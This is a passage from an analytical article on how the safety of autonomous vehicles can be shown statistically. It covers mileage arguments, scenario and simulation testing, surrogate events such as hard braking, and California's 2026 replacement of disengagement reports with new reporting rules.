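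Past driving can support a safety claim about future driving only if both are of the same kind. A year without a mishap with safety drivers can justify more driving with safety drivers, but not removing them, because the vehicle has no record of driving alone. To justify removing them, the company would have to either start again with a small driverless fleet and a new prior belief, or count every takeover that might have prevented a mishap as a mishap.

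### When the software and the roads change

All these calculations assume that future miles will be like past ones. In December 2025, Philip Koopman wrote in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread that the RAND paper was dated, because earlier experience could be invalidated by every change in the environment and every software update, perhaps weekly. He added that human crash rates are hard to determine and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark, such as the average for all driving when their own vehicles drive in easier conditions.

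Peter Ladkin, the safety engineer who had started the thread, disagreed. He replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that neither the questions nor the calculations were outdated, although he was disappointed that the paper cited neither of the 1993 papers. Koopman's objections seriously weaken any claim that a vehicle is safe because it has driven a certain distance, but they don't undermine RAND's conclusion that distance alone can't support such a claim in any reasonable time. Strigini described the assumption that nothing changes as a best case. If a claim lacks enough evidence even then, updates and new roads can only weaken it further.

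In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the systems engineer Les Chambers took the strictest view, arguing that changing a line of code or a single parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. If he is right, a company could count only the miles driven by its latest version. Waymo drove 3.3 million test miles in California in the latest year, or about 64,000 a week. If it updated its software weekly, a week without a fatality would show only that the fatality rate is probably below one per 21,000 miles, a limit about 4,300 times the human rate.

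Zhao and colleagues offer a middle position, in which the assessor states a probability that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier example:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 |
| 99 percent | About 19 million |
| 80 percent | About 170 million |

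A 1 percent doubt about an update therefore requires more miles than Waymo's California test program drives in five years, although Waymo's driverless fleet could have driven them in about six months at its 2024 pace. The last mileage figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor has no direct belief about the new version's safety, only a weaker one about how it compares with the old version. The same theorem applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city.

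The mix of conditions in testing must also resemble that of future driving. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety, and note that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a fleet will operate. Even a representative mix can hide a high risk in one condition. If 2 percent of a fleet's driving is on snow, 275 million representative miles include 5.5 million snowy ones. Having no deaths in those snowy miles is compatible with a fatality rate on snow 50 times the human average. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a reduction in total harm only a starting point for judging safety.

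The formulas also treat each mile as independent of the others. Bishop and colleagues consider this a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare, but it is less convincing for a fleet in which every vehicle runs the same software and many repeat the same routes. A thousand clean trips through one intersection provide much less information than one clean trip through each of a thousand intersections. A faulty update that reached every vehicle at once could also cause clusters of crashes, which these models treat as very unlikely.

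The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock report that US fatalities fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If the benchmark rate halved, autonomous vehicles would have to drive twice as far without a fatality to show that they meet it.

### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most developers try to avoid these distances by testing selected dangerous scenarios, usually in simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that such tests need a statistical basis before anyone can use them to estimate residual risk. They propose measuring the probability that a vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. If wᵢ is the share of real scenarios that belong to category i and θᵢ is the vehicle's failure probability in that category, the overall probability is

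θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ.

Scenario tests can estimate the θᵢ efficiently, but only real driving can provide the weights wᵢ, which change with roads and traffic. Without the weights, a tester may spend most of the effort on faults that hardly ever matter. An old study of IBM software found that more than 60 percent of the software's faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

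The weights also determine which kind of testing finds more dangerous faults. Suppose a vehicle has one fault, which makes it fail in 2 percent of the scenarios in one of ten categories. A company can run 1,000 tests, either 100 in each category or 1,000 drawn at random from ordinary driving:

| Share of real driving in the faulty category | Chance that scenario tests miss the fault | Chance that random tests miss it |
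|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 13 percent | 82 percent |
| 40 percent | 13 percent | 0.03 percent |

Scenario testing is much better at finding the fault when it is in the rare category, but much worse when it is in the common category, where it would do far more harm.

A simulator must also reproduce real failure rates. In an example from the 2025 paper, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The simulator fails a test that requires the two rates to agree within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence. After engineers improve the simulator, it passes, and 50,000 further simulated scenarios give a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 3.0 percent for the near-miss rate.

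That narrow interval describes the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 2 to 5 percent, and a tolerance of two percentage points would be useless for fatalities, which occur about once in 92 million miles of human driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that when failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none. Agreement between the road and the simulator is then weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, and trust in it has to come from evidence about its physical models and how its developers built it. They leave the method for combining that evidence with test results to future work.

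## Can more frequent events stand in for crashes?

Crashes are too rare to measure in a practical amount of testing, but the events that lead to them are much more common. For every crash, a vehicle may brake hard or come within a second of hitting something many times. A surrogate event is a recorded event that happens more often than a crash and that analysts use to estimate crash risk. Hard braking, which features in California's new reporting rules, is one example. The estimate has the form

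crash rate = rate of surrogate events × probability that one ends in a crash.

A test program can measure the first factor quickly. The second is harder, because few surrogate events end in a crash.

Takeovers are surrogates too, and the second factor is easy to forget. In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng compared about 20 disengagements per million miles for a leading automated vehicle with 1.9 crashes per million miles for American drivers, and concluded that the vehicle was still more than ten times less safe. This treats every disengagement as a crash. The version they published in 2024 omits the comparison.

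### Multiplying a trigger by a failure

Some crashes need two things to happen: something triggers the danger, and the vehicle fails to deal with it. If an analyst can measure each one separately, nobody has to wait for them to coincide. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, demonstrate this with a car that drives along a straight road and brakes for stationary objects:

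collisions per km = objects per km × probability of missing an object.

If a car encounters less than one object per 100 km and fails to detect fewer than one in 1,000 of them, multiplying the two rates gives less than one collision per 100,000 km. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that Annex C of ISO 21448 has adopted this method.

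Both factors are uncertain, so the analyst needs an upper limit on each. If the first limit has a probability α₁ of being too low and the second has a probability α₂, the chance that at least one is too low is no more than α₁ + α₂. The product of the limits is therefore an upper limit on the product of the factors, with confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). For 95 percent confidence, the analyst can choose any α₁ and α₂ that add up to 0.05.

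The division matters when one factor is better measured than the other. Suppose a survey of 100,000 km of road finds 100 objects, and the car detects all 10,000 objects that engineers put in front of it on a test track:

| Doubt allowed for objects | Doubt allowed for misses | Limit on objects per 1,000 km | Limit on misses per 10,000 objects | Limit on collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
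| 1% | 4% | 1.26 | 3.2 | 0.41 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.22 | 3.7 | 0.45 |
| 4% | 1% | 1.19 | 4.6 | 0.55 |

The survey counted 100 events, so raising the confidence level barely changes its limit. The track test found no misses, so its limit rises steeply as the confidence level goes up. Most of the allowed chance of error should therefore go to the limit on misses. The analyst must choose the split before seeing the data, because picking the most favorable one afterwards would invalidate the confidence level.

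The method can save a lot of driving. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider a car that misses one object in 2,000, on a road with one object per 2,000 km. They calculate that engineers would need about 26,500 km of survey driving and 15,922 test objects to show with 90 percent confidence that the car has less than one collision per million km. Counting collisions instead would take roughly 4 million km for a similar chance of success. But the saving depends on creating the objects artificially, because a car would have to drive nearly 32 million km on that road to meet 15,922 of them. The objects on the test track must therefore be as hard to detect as real ones. Companies face the same problem when they plant faults to test safety drivers.

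A car's camera also captures several frames of each object as the car approaches. If the system misses an object in one frame out of 1,000 and gets five frames, the chance of missing it in all five is one in 1,000 trillion if the errors are independent, but still one in 1,000 if whatever hides the object hides it in every frame. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that errors repeat in every frame when arguing that a system is safe, and that errors are independent when arguing that it is unsafe. Many systems would appear safe under one assumption and unsafe under the other, and the method could not prove them to be either.

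ISO 21448 also breaks down what happens after a failure. Suppose a vehicle sometimes brakes hard for no reason, and the acceptable rate of resulting injuries is one per 10 million km. Another car is following closely 20 percent of the time, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10 percent of those cases, and 25 percent of the collisions injure somebody. One needless braking event in 200 then causes an injury, so the vehicle may brake needlessly once per 50,000 km. By the rule of three, engineers could demonstrate that braking rate by driving 150,000 km without a needless braking event. Demonstrating the injury rate directly would take 30 million km without an injury.

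The acceptable rate in that argument depends heavily on the three percentages. If following drivers fail 30 percent of the time, it drops to once per 150,000 km. Betschinske and colleagues note that the breakdown gives no confidence levels for its terms. They also cite a warning that the percentages can depend on the vehicle, since an automated driving system influences which situations it gets into. For example, a vehicle that brakes needlessly, and does so mostly in dense traffic, will have someone close behind it in far more than 20 percent of those cases.

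Vaicenavicius and colleagues present reuse as a major advantage of their method. A survey of objects on the road can serve any vehicle that drives there, and they suggest that a limit on a camera system's errors could carry over to another function that uses the camera. Reusing the survey is reasonable while the roads stay the same, but reusing the error limit is risky. Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to adjust a probability measured on an earlier system. One study they review tries to avoid the problem by running new emergency-braking software on recordings from older vehicles. This approach still requires showing that the software makes the same mix of false collision predictions on the old recordings as it would with the new vehicle's sensors.

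Hazards that the analyst left out are a more basic problem, because the calculated rate doesn't include them. The straight-road example has no other cars, so needless braking can never cause harm in it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a separate calculation for each further hazard. They also concede that for a system whose workings nobody can inspect, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for rare combinations of conditions.

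### When a hazard meets a failure

In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022), Popov, Buerkle and colleagues at City, University of London and Intel build this idea into a model that follows a vehicle through time. The vehicle drives normally until a road hazard appears, and its perception system either recognizes the hazard or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can disappear by itself, cause an accident, or be recognized late, when an accident may no longer be avoidable.

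The hazard rate comes from drone recordings of German highways. The researchers counted a hazard whenever the time to collision would fall below five seconds if the car in front slowed and the car behind sped up. By this loose definition, each hazard lasts about four seconds, and a car traveling at 100 to 130 km/h meets the next one about 18 seconds later. At that rate, a car would meet roughly 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours, which is just over a year of continuous driving.

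If the vehicle overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it has almost a 2 percent chance of an accident in that time. If it overlooks five in 10,000, the chance is about 8 percent. Both results are within the paper's target of one severe accident per 100,000 hours, or about a 9 percent chance over the same period. The acceptable failure rate is therefore much higher than the acceptable accident rate, because most failures do not lead to an accident.

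Popov and colleagues had no data on how often an accident follows when the vehicle notices a hazard late, so they assumed one or two cases in 10,000. The 2 percent figure would rise or fall almost in proportion to this assumption, and it comes from only about 150 overlooked hazards. The researchers acknowledge this and vary the parameters they could not measure to see which ones matter.

Responses to *recognized* hazards mattered most. When the researchers assumed that one recognized hazard in a million leads to an accident, the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours rose above 80 percent, because that small probability applied to 1.5 million hazards. A company that measured only how often its vehicle fails to recognize hazards could miss most of the risk.

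*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to intersections and different speeds. Responses to recognized hazards again had the largest effect on accident risk. But when the vehicle overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and responded perfectly to the rest, its chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was only about 0.1 percent, compared with more than 30 percent in the 2022 model. The two models cover different roads and make different assumptions about what happens after a late detection, so neither figure is a forecast for a real vehicle.

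Both models also use hazard rates from human drivers. An automated vehicle that keeps more distance from other vehicles would meet fewer hazards than the drivers on the German highways, and one that brakes unexpectedly could create new hazards.

### Extrapolating from near misses to contact

Extreme value theory is a way to estimate how often a very rare event will happen, using data on less extreme events of the same kind. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For driving, an analyst records how close a vehicle comes to hitting things, fits a curve to the closest encounters and extends the curve to estimate how often the vehicle will hit something.

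A common version uses only the encounters beyond some threshold, such as those with a time to collision below one second. If y is how far below the threshold an encounter gets, the theory says that for a sufficiently extreme threshold,

P(excess greater than y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how far a typical encounter goes past the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly encounters become rarer as they get more extreme. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, no encounter can go past a certain limit.

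Suppose a vehicle has 400 encounters below one second in a million miles, and σ is 0.1 seconds. Contact happens when the time to collision reaches zero, one full second past the threshold:

| Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter ends in contact | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 1 in 1,050,000 | 0.0004 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.39 |

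With 400 encounters and a best estimate of zero, the 95 percent confidence interval for ξ runs from about −0.1 to 0.1, so the data are compatible with every row. The example is deliberately difficult because the distance from the threshold to contact is ten times σ. If encounters often came within a few tenths of a second of contact, the extrapolation would be shorter and the range much narrower. A higher threshold would add encounters but also bring in more ordinary driving, which may not follow the curve.

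The main application to automated vehicles that Betschinske and colleagues review is a series of studies in which Åsljung and colleagues applied the theory to recordings of ordinary driving, using measures of how close a car came to the one ahead. Their collision estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required far less driving than counting collisions would. But the estimates depended strongly on which measure of danger the researchers chose and were sensitive to other choices in the analysis.

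Agreement with traffic statistics is encouraging, but that check is available only for human drivers, whose crash rate is already known. Someone applying the method to a new vehicle could not tell whether they had chosen the right measure. Betschinske and colleagues call the approach very promising, though they found no criteria for choosing the measure. (Schrimpf, one of the review's two lead authors, has proposed a version of the method for emergency-braking systems.)

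The curve also depends on the assumption that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a driver who follows too closely and usually brakes in time, but less plausible for software that handles nearly every situation with a wide margin and occasionally fails to detect a truck. No series of near misses would lead up to a resulting crash, and a software update could add such a fault without changing the distribution of near misses.

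Safety drivers make the extrapolation even harder, because taking over early keeps the time to collision high and makes the vehicle look safer. Replaying these encounters in simulation could help estimate what would have happened without the takeover, but the simulator would add errors.

### Sampling dangerous traffic more often

A simulator can produce rare situations as often as an engineer wants. If the engineer knows how rare they are on real roads, it is possible to correct for having simulated too many of them. This is importance sampling. If p₀(x) is the probability of traffic situation x on the road and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, each simulated crash counts as

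w(x) = p₀(x) / q(x)

crashes. The estimated crash probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of simulations.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the test vehicle crashes in one of every 100 such cases, so it crashes on one drive in a million. An engineer simulates 10,000 drives and includes a cut-in in half of them. The vehicle crashes about 50 times. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million. Without importance sampling, the engineer would need about 50 million simulated drives to see 50 crashes.

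In practice, engineers don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that searches for them. It simulates a batch of highway drives, picks out those with the shortest times to collision, makes similar traffic more likely in the next batch, and repeats. The simulated drivers imitate people in US government recordings of highway traffic. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary random simulation. The simulator also ran faster than real time, so the researchers estimated a total speed-up over road testing of 10 to 300 times for each processor.

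A year later, two of the researchers and another colleague tested a real product, OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI that relies on its driver to watch the road. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses a different search technique, splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of simulated drives reach a first level of danger, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on through four levels, the probability of reaching the fourth is one in 10,000. At each level, the program discards the safest drives and replaces them with altered copies of the more dangerous ones.

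A simulation counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. This happened in about one in 10,000 ten-second highway simulations, or once every 1,250 miles. A program trained on the failures the search had found then generated more like them. With this program, estimating the failure rate took about a hundredth as many simulations as random sampling for the same precision. The random-sampling estimate used as a reference was not very precise itself, since 160,000 simulations would contain only about 16 failures at that rate.

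Testing components separately can miss problems in how they work together. In one simulated crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of that warning and accelerated into the car. Norden and colleagues say that neither component failed catastrophically by itself, and that nobody could have found the problem by studying either one alone. An analyst who multiplied separate failure rates for perception and planning would probably have missed it.

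The figure of 1,250 miles applies to OpenPilot in this simulator. Most cars with OpenPilot also have radar, which the simulator couldn't model, so a real car might have avoided some of the crashes. OpenPilot also disengages when its driver stops paying attention, which the simulations left out. The traffic model matters just as much. In the cut-in example, if dangerous cut-ins happen twice as often on real roads as in the model, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, however many drives the engineer simulates.

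The traffic model is built from recordings of people driving among other people, and O'Kelly and colleagues note that such recordings don't show how people interact with automated vehicles. If motorists cut in front of a cautious robotaxi more often than they would a human driver, the weights will be wrong. Situations that the model never generates receive no weight.

The same correction could in principle apply to road tests. A company could send its vehicles to difficult intersections more often and give those miles less weight. Betschinske and colleagues found proposals for choosing test routes this way but no study that combined them with importance sampling. They doubt that anyone can describe the conditions on a real route well enough to calculate the weights. Weights calculated for one vehicle might also be useless for another that has trouble with different roads.

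Weighting is also difficult in simulation when traffic is complex. The weight of a situation is the product of the weights for everything in it, including each car's speed, position and behavior. If the weights for one variable have a variance of 0.1, the product of 100 such weights for independent variables has a variance of about 14,000, so a few simulations with very large weights can determine the estimate. Liu and Feng say this is why most tests based on importance sampling cover only simple scenarios.

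Their group's answer, published in 2023, is dense deep reinforcement learning. It trains the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous maneuvers, learning only from moments when a crash is a real possibility. Liu and Feng report that this greatly reduces the random error in training. The method makes the search for crashes more efficient, but the crash rate it produces still depends on how well the traffic model matches real traffic.

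### Why rarity limits learned models of danger

Liu and Feng argue that software struggles to learn about danger because dangerous events are rare, a problem they call the "curse of rarity". It affects the software that drives the vehicle, the software that monitors it, and the simulated motorists in a safety test.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the network's settings to handle each one better, and averages those changes. If one example in a million involves danger, a batch of 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none, so nearly every step adjusts the network only to differences among safe moments.

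Liu and Feng prove that ignoring the safe examples in training would reduce the variance of the average adjustment by a factor of at least 1/b, where b is again the share of examples that involve danger. They assume that the adjustments from safe examples cancel out on average, and that individual adjustments are typically as large for safe examples as for dangerous ones. If one example in a million is dangerous, the factor is at least a million.

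An event that is ten times rarer produces at least ten times the variance. Liu and Feng call this exponential growth with rarity because they define rarity as a logarithm. They also say that their second assumption holds best at the start of training. Once a network has learned to handle ordinary driving, safe examples should lead to smaller adjustments, so the increase in variance may be smaller than the theorem implies.

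Training only on dangerous moments removes the noise from safe driving but doesn't provide more of them, since a million recorded moments still contain only one useful example. Liu and Feng point out that the network needs near misses in addition to crashes, because it has to learn both what works and what fails.

Training on dangerous moments also requires a way to recognize them, which may be what the network is supposed to learn. If engineers select the examples with a rule based on time to collision, the network will learn little about hazards that the rule doesn't detect. Tesla has proposed flagging moments when its software would have driven differently from the human driver, though Liu and Feng say the literature gives no details. Many of these disagreements, like many takeovers, would have nothing to do with danger.

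People seem to learn to handle rare dangers without much experience of them. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and most never crash during that time. They can recognize a mattress falling off a truck as dangerous without having seen it happen, because they know about mattresses, trucks and gravity. Liu and Feng suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images might bring similar general knowledge to driving, although such models also produce false information. A vehicle with this knowledge might need fewer dangerous examples to learn from, but engineers would still need dangerous situations to test whether it had learned to handle them.

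## What has California put in place of the takeover count?

California stopped relying on disengagement reports under rules adopted on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies that test vehicles must now report miles driven, crashes, hard braking, police notices of traffic violations, driverless vehicles that get stuck, and takeovers that follow a system failure. To get a permit, they must also drive a minimum number of test miles and describe their safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

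Companies must start reporting system failures, stuck vehicles, miles and braking 120 days after the final testing rules take effect, later than some other duties under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, these reporting duties began on 26 August 2026. Most reports for September, the first full month, would then be due by 15 October, and the braking reports by 30 October.

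### Why the department dropped disengagements

The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It said the old reporting duty covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions."

The old legal definition covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. The new description is closer to what some companies filed, since Khan and colleagues found many precautionary takeovers in the reports. The department could instead have kept the narrower definition and added what it had always lacked, a test for deciding when safety required a takeover.

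The California DMV's first draft, published in April 2025, still included disengagement reports. Companies opposed expanding them and argued that reports of disengagements, system failures and stuck vehicles all cover similar situations, in which the automated driving system stops driving. They said disengagements also include many discretionary and routine takeovers, so they have the weakest connection to safety of the three and are burdensome to report. The DMV accepted this argument and removed the requirement.

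The companies were right that many takeovers are needless. However, a system can be dangerous while it is still able to drive. It can misjudge a pedestrian and head toward them without detecting a problem, and it stops driving only because the human takes the wheel.

Consumer advocates attended a public hearing on the draft in June 2025, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, but in explaining this change the department gives only the arguments in favor. The change deprives Consumer Watchdog and similar groups of the figure that Consumer Watchdog used against Nuro in February 2026.

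### What each measure can detect

| Reported event | Who or what detects it | Unsafe states it misses | Events it counts without danger from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after a system failure | The safety driver or the software, but the company decides whether it qualifies | Those nobody reacts to, and perhaps bad decisions without a malfunction | A smooth handover after a minor fault |
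| Driverless vehicle stuck in a traffic lane | Company staff | Dangerous driving that doesn't end in a stop | A short stop on an empty street |
| Hard braking | The vehicle's log | Hazards for which the software doesn't brake hard, and all hazards on slower roads | Correct braking for somebody else's mistake |
| Crash | The company | Near misses | Another car hitting the stationary test vehicle from behind |
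| Police notice | A police officer | Anything out of an officer's sight | A minor violation on an empty road |

None of these measures gives the miss rate.

### Takeovers after a system failure

The closest replacement for a disengagement is a takeover in response to what the regulation calls a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV defines this as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The definition includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

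Under the new rule, companies must report these takeovers whatever their simulations predict, so Waymo can no longer leave one out just because a simulated replay ended harmlessly. Each report must give the time, the location to within about 10 meters, and the cause in plain language. Companies no longer have to report who or what started the takeover.

It is unclear whether companies must report a takeover that corrected a bad driving decision if nothing had malfunctioned. For example, the software might detect a cyclist, wrongly predict that the cyclist will stop, and pull out, and the safety driver might brake just in time. Every component worked as designed, so a company could conclude that there was no malfunction and nothing to report. Another company could reasonably argue that a system that misjudges cyclists cannot drive reliably. The required categories of cause give some support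 to this broader reading, because they include software issues and the actions of other road users.

The choice could change the count a lot. Two of the 30 takeovers in Seegert and colleagues' tests of the Volkswagen van followed a lost connection to the steering, which is clearly a malfunction. In others, the software lost track of an object or misread a red light, or the van stopped and couldn't continue. A company with a strict reading might report only a few of the 30, while one with the broadest reading might report 24, leaving out only the six in which the van was driving safely and legally.

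Khan and colleagues studied California's filings and attributed only 17 percent of disengagements with a known cause to hardware or software faults. If companies read the new rule strictly, they could leave out most of the disengagements they used to report. The vehicles would then seem much better than in earlier years even if they had not changed.

A narrower count can have higher precision and still be less useful. The vehicle in the earlier example had 100 takeovers per million miles, five of them necessary. If 20 of the 100 followed a malfunction, including two of the necessary ones, counting only those 20 would raise precision from 5 to 10 percent but leave out three of the five necessary takeovers.

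Failures that nobody reacted to are also missing. The regulation requires a company applying for a driverless testing permit to report all system failures "that occurred" in the previous year, which could include failures that the driver missed but engineers found in the log. But the California DMV says the requirement applies only when a test driver takes over.

### Stuck vehicles and hard braking

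For driverless tests, companies must report every "vehicle immobilization". This is a stop in an active traffic lane after which the vehicle can't continue and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Staff can hardly overlook such a stop, so this count is probably fairly complete. But the count includes vehicles that stop when their software fails and omits those that drive on through a red light. The reports help to separate serious stops from trivial ones because they must state how long the vehicle was stopped, whether it was on rail tracks, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

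Companies must report braking by the automated driving system when all of these conditions are met:

- the vehicle slows at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second
- braking reduces its speed by at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 miles per hour
- the posted speed limit is 35 miles per hour or higher.

A vehicle traveling at 35 miles per hour could brake to a stop in about 25 meters without reaching the first threshold.

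This measure requires much less judgment than the others, because software can apply the thresholds to the vehicle's log. The report must also include the type of object the system was braking for, its distance and how fast the gap was closing. An outside analyst could therefore calculate the time to collision and distinguish braking with one second left from braking with five, which was not possible with the disengagement reports.

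The California DMV changed the thresholds in its draft to avoid counting "benign safety maneuvers" and limited the measure to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. This makes sense for finding vehicles that brake for no reason, but even emergency stops go unreported on streets with lower speed limits, which many pedestrians and cyclists use.

The report lists the type of object the system perceived, so if the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the report will list a pedestrian. If the software brakes for "no recognized object", needless braking is a plausible explanation. The department dropped a proposal to make companies explain what caused each braking event, because that would have taken a lot of manual work.

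The braking count misses cases where the vehicle doesn't brake at all, which may be the most dangerous failure. In the Tempe crash, Uber's delay on emergency action ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for half a second of hard braking. A vehicle that detects fewer hazards could have fewer braking events and more crashes. Braking by the safety driver doesn't count either. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the software misjudged, and the company sees no malfunction, neither the braking report nor the system-failure report will include the incident.

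### Miles, crashes and police notices

Companies must report each vehicle's autonomous miles every month, separately for tests with and without a safety driver. The old statewide rates were hard to interpret because they mixed the two. The regulation does not require companies to break down the miles by speed limit, though, so an analyst can't calculate a proper braking rate. Suppose two identical vehicles each have one reportable braking event per 1,000 miles on roads with limits of at least 35 miles per hour, but one does 80 percent of its driving on such roads and the other 20 percent. Dividing each vehicle's events by all its miles makes the first vehicle's rate four times as high as the second's.

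Software versions are a similar problem. The California DMV requires companies to state the version when they register a test vehicle, but not in the monthly reports. An analyst who sees a change in the rate may not know whether it followed an update.

Companies must send California the full reports they file with the federal government on crashes in the state. This requirement will continue even if the federal government ends its reporting order. An analyst can use crashes and miles from the same test program to calculate the supervised crash rate, which is c in the sum hu = c + hpt. Estimating the other term, the rate of crashes that takeovers prevented, still requires replays or expert judgment.

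Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an autonomous vehicle commit an apparent traffic violation. The company must pass the information to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices can reveal bad driving decisions even when the system hasn't malfunctioned, and the company doesn't decide which decisions count. An officer who saw the red-light violation in Koopman's hypothetical example could report it, but a vehicle tested mostly where there are few police would receive few notices however badly it drove.

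### Minimum test mileage

A company must test with a safety driver before it can test without one, and a driverless vehicle must complete driverless testing before it can enter commercial service. The required distances come from the testing rules and the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The last column applies the rule of three to a company that has no events of a given kind, such as crashes, over the minimum distance:

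| Vehicle and stage | Minimum miles | 95 percent upper limit, events per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle, each phase | 50,000 | 60 |
| Light vehicle, expanding a driverless permit | 25,000 | 120 |
| Low-speed vehicle, each phase | 10,000 | 300 |
| Heavy vehicle, each phase | 500,000 | 6 |
| Heavy vehicle, expanding a driverless permit | 250,000 | 12 |

Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. A vehicle that drives 50,000 miles without a reportable crash could still have a crash rate about 15 times as high. To show with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle crashes no more often than those drivers, a company would need about 740,000 miles without a reportable crash.

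In the first phase, the limits in the table apply to the vehicle and safety driver together. If the safety driver catches 84 percent of unsafe states, as Waymo's may have done in 2019, driving 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only rates above about 375 crashes per million miles for the vehicle alone. The driverless phase removes this problem but exposes the public to the vehicle's full risk.

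The regulation requires a minimum number of test miles but not a clean record, so a company can crash during the test and still reach the minimum. Waymo's California test program covers 50,000 miles in less than a week, and Nuro drove three times that distance in a year, with 244 disengagements. For heavy vehicles, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles can come from other states if the company supplies the required reports.

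These minimums can still be useful as entry requirements. They give the department some data, and a vehicle that would crash every few thousand miles on its own will probably show problems even with a safety driver. The company must submit an assessment of its test results with its application, and the department can request more information or refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. But the regulation sets no maximum rate of failures, braking events or crashes, so the decision depends on the department's judgment.

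To put a driverless vehicle into commercial service, a company must submit data on its miles, crashes, hard braking and immobilizations. The standard data for this last step do not include takeovers.

### What the safety case adds

Road tests cover too few miles to show much about safety, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources. The California DMV requires companies to describe their safety case when they apply for or renew a testing permit. The description must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety.

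Safety of the intended function covers bad decisions by a system that isn't malfunctioning, so the safety case should address what the system-failure reports may leave out. Companies must also describe their testing, which may include how they look for dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified. That description would be a good place to report the results of planted faults, reviews of recordings and replays of takeovers, but the regulation doesn't specifically require any of them.

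The California DMV receives a description of the evidence rather than all of it. The department may consult outside experts and request more information about particular incidents. It says that the supporting evidence can be highly technical and very long, and that no single safety standard exists for automated driving systems. Both points are reasonable, but the arrangement makes it difficult for the department to find an error that the company has missed. Companies can also redact confidential business information from the public version.

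An assessor has to rely heavily on the safety case, because the required 50,000 driverless miles will almost certainly not reveal a mistake in it. Suppose the safety case convinces an assessor, with 90 percent confidence, that a vehicle is 100 times less likely than human drivers to cause a death. Under conservative Bayesian inference, 50,000 driverless miles without a fatality would raise the assessor's confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers from 90 percent to about 90.005 percent.

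A safety case can also become outdated. Permits last two years, and companies must submit a new description of their safety case when they renew a permit or make certain changes to a driverless permit, such as adding a new area or type of road. Software updates are not among those changes, so a company that updates its software every week could release about 100 versions before it has to describe its safety case again. The department had proposed requiring a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change, but removed the requirement after commenters called it unclear and burdensome.
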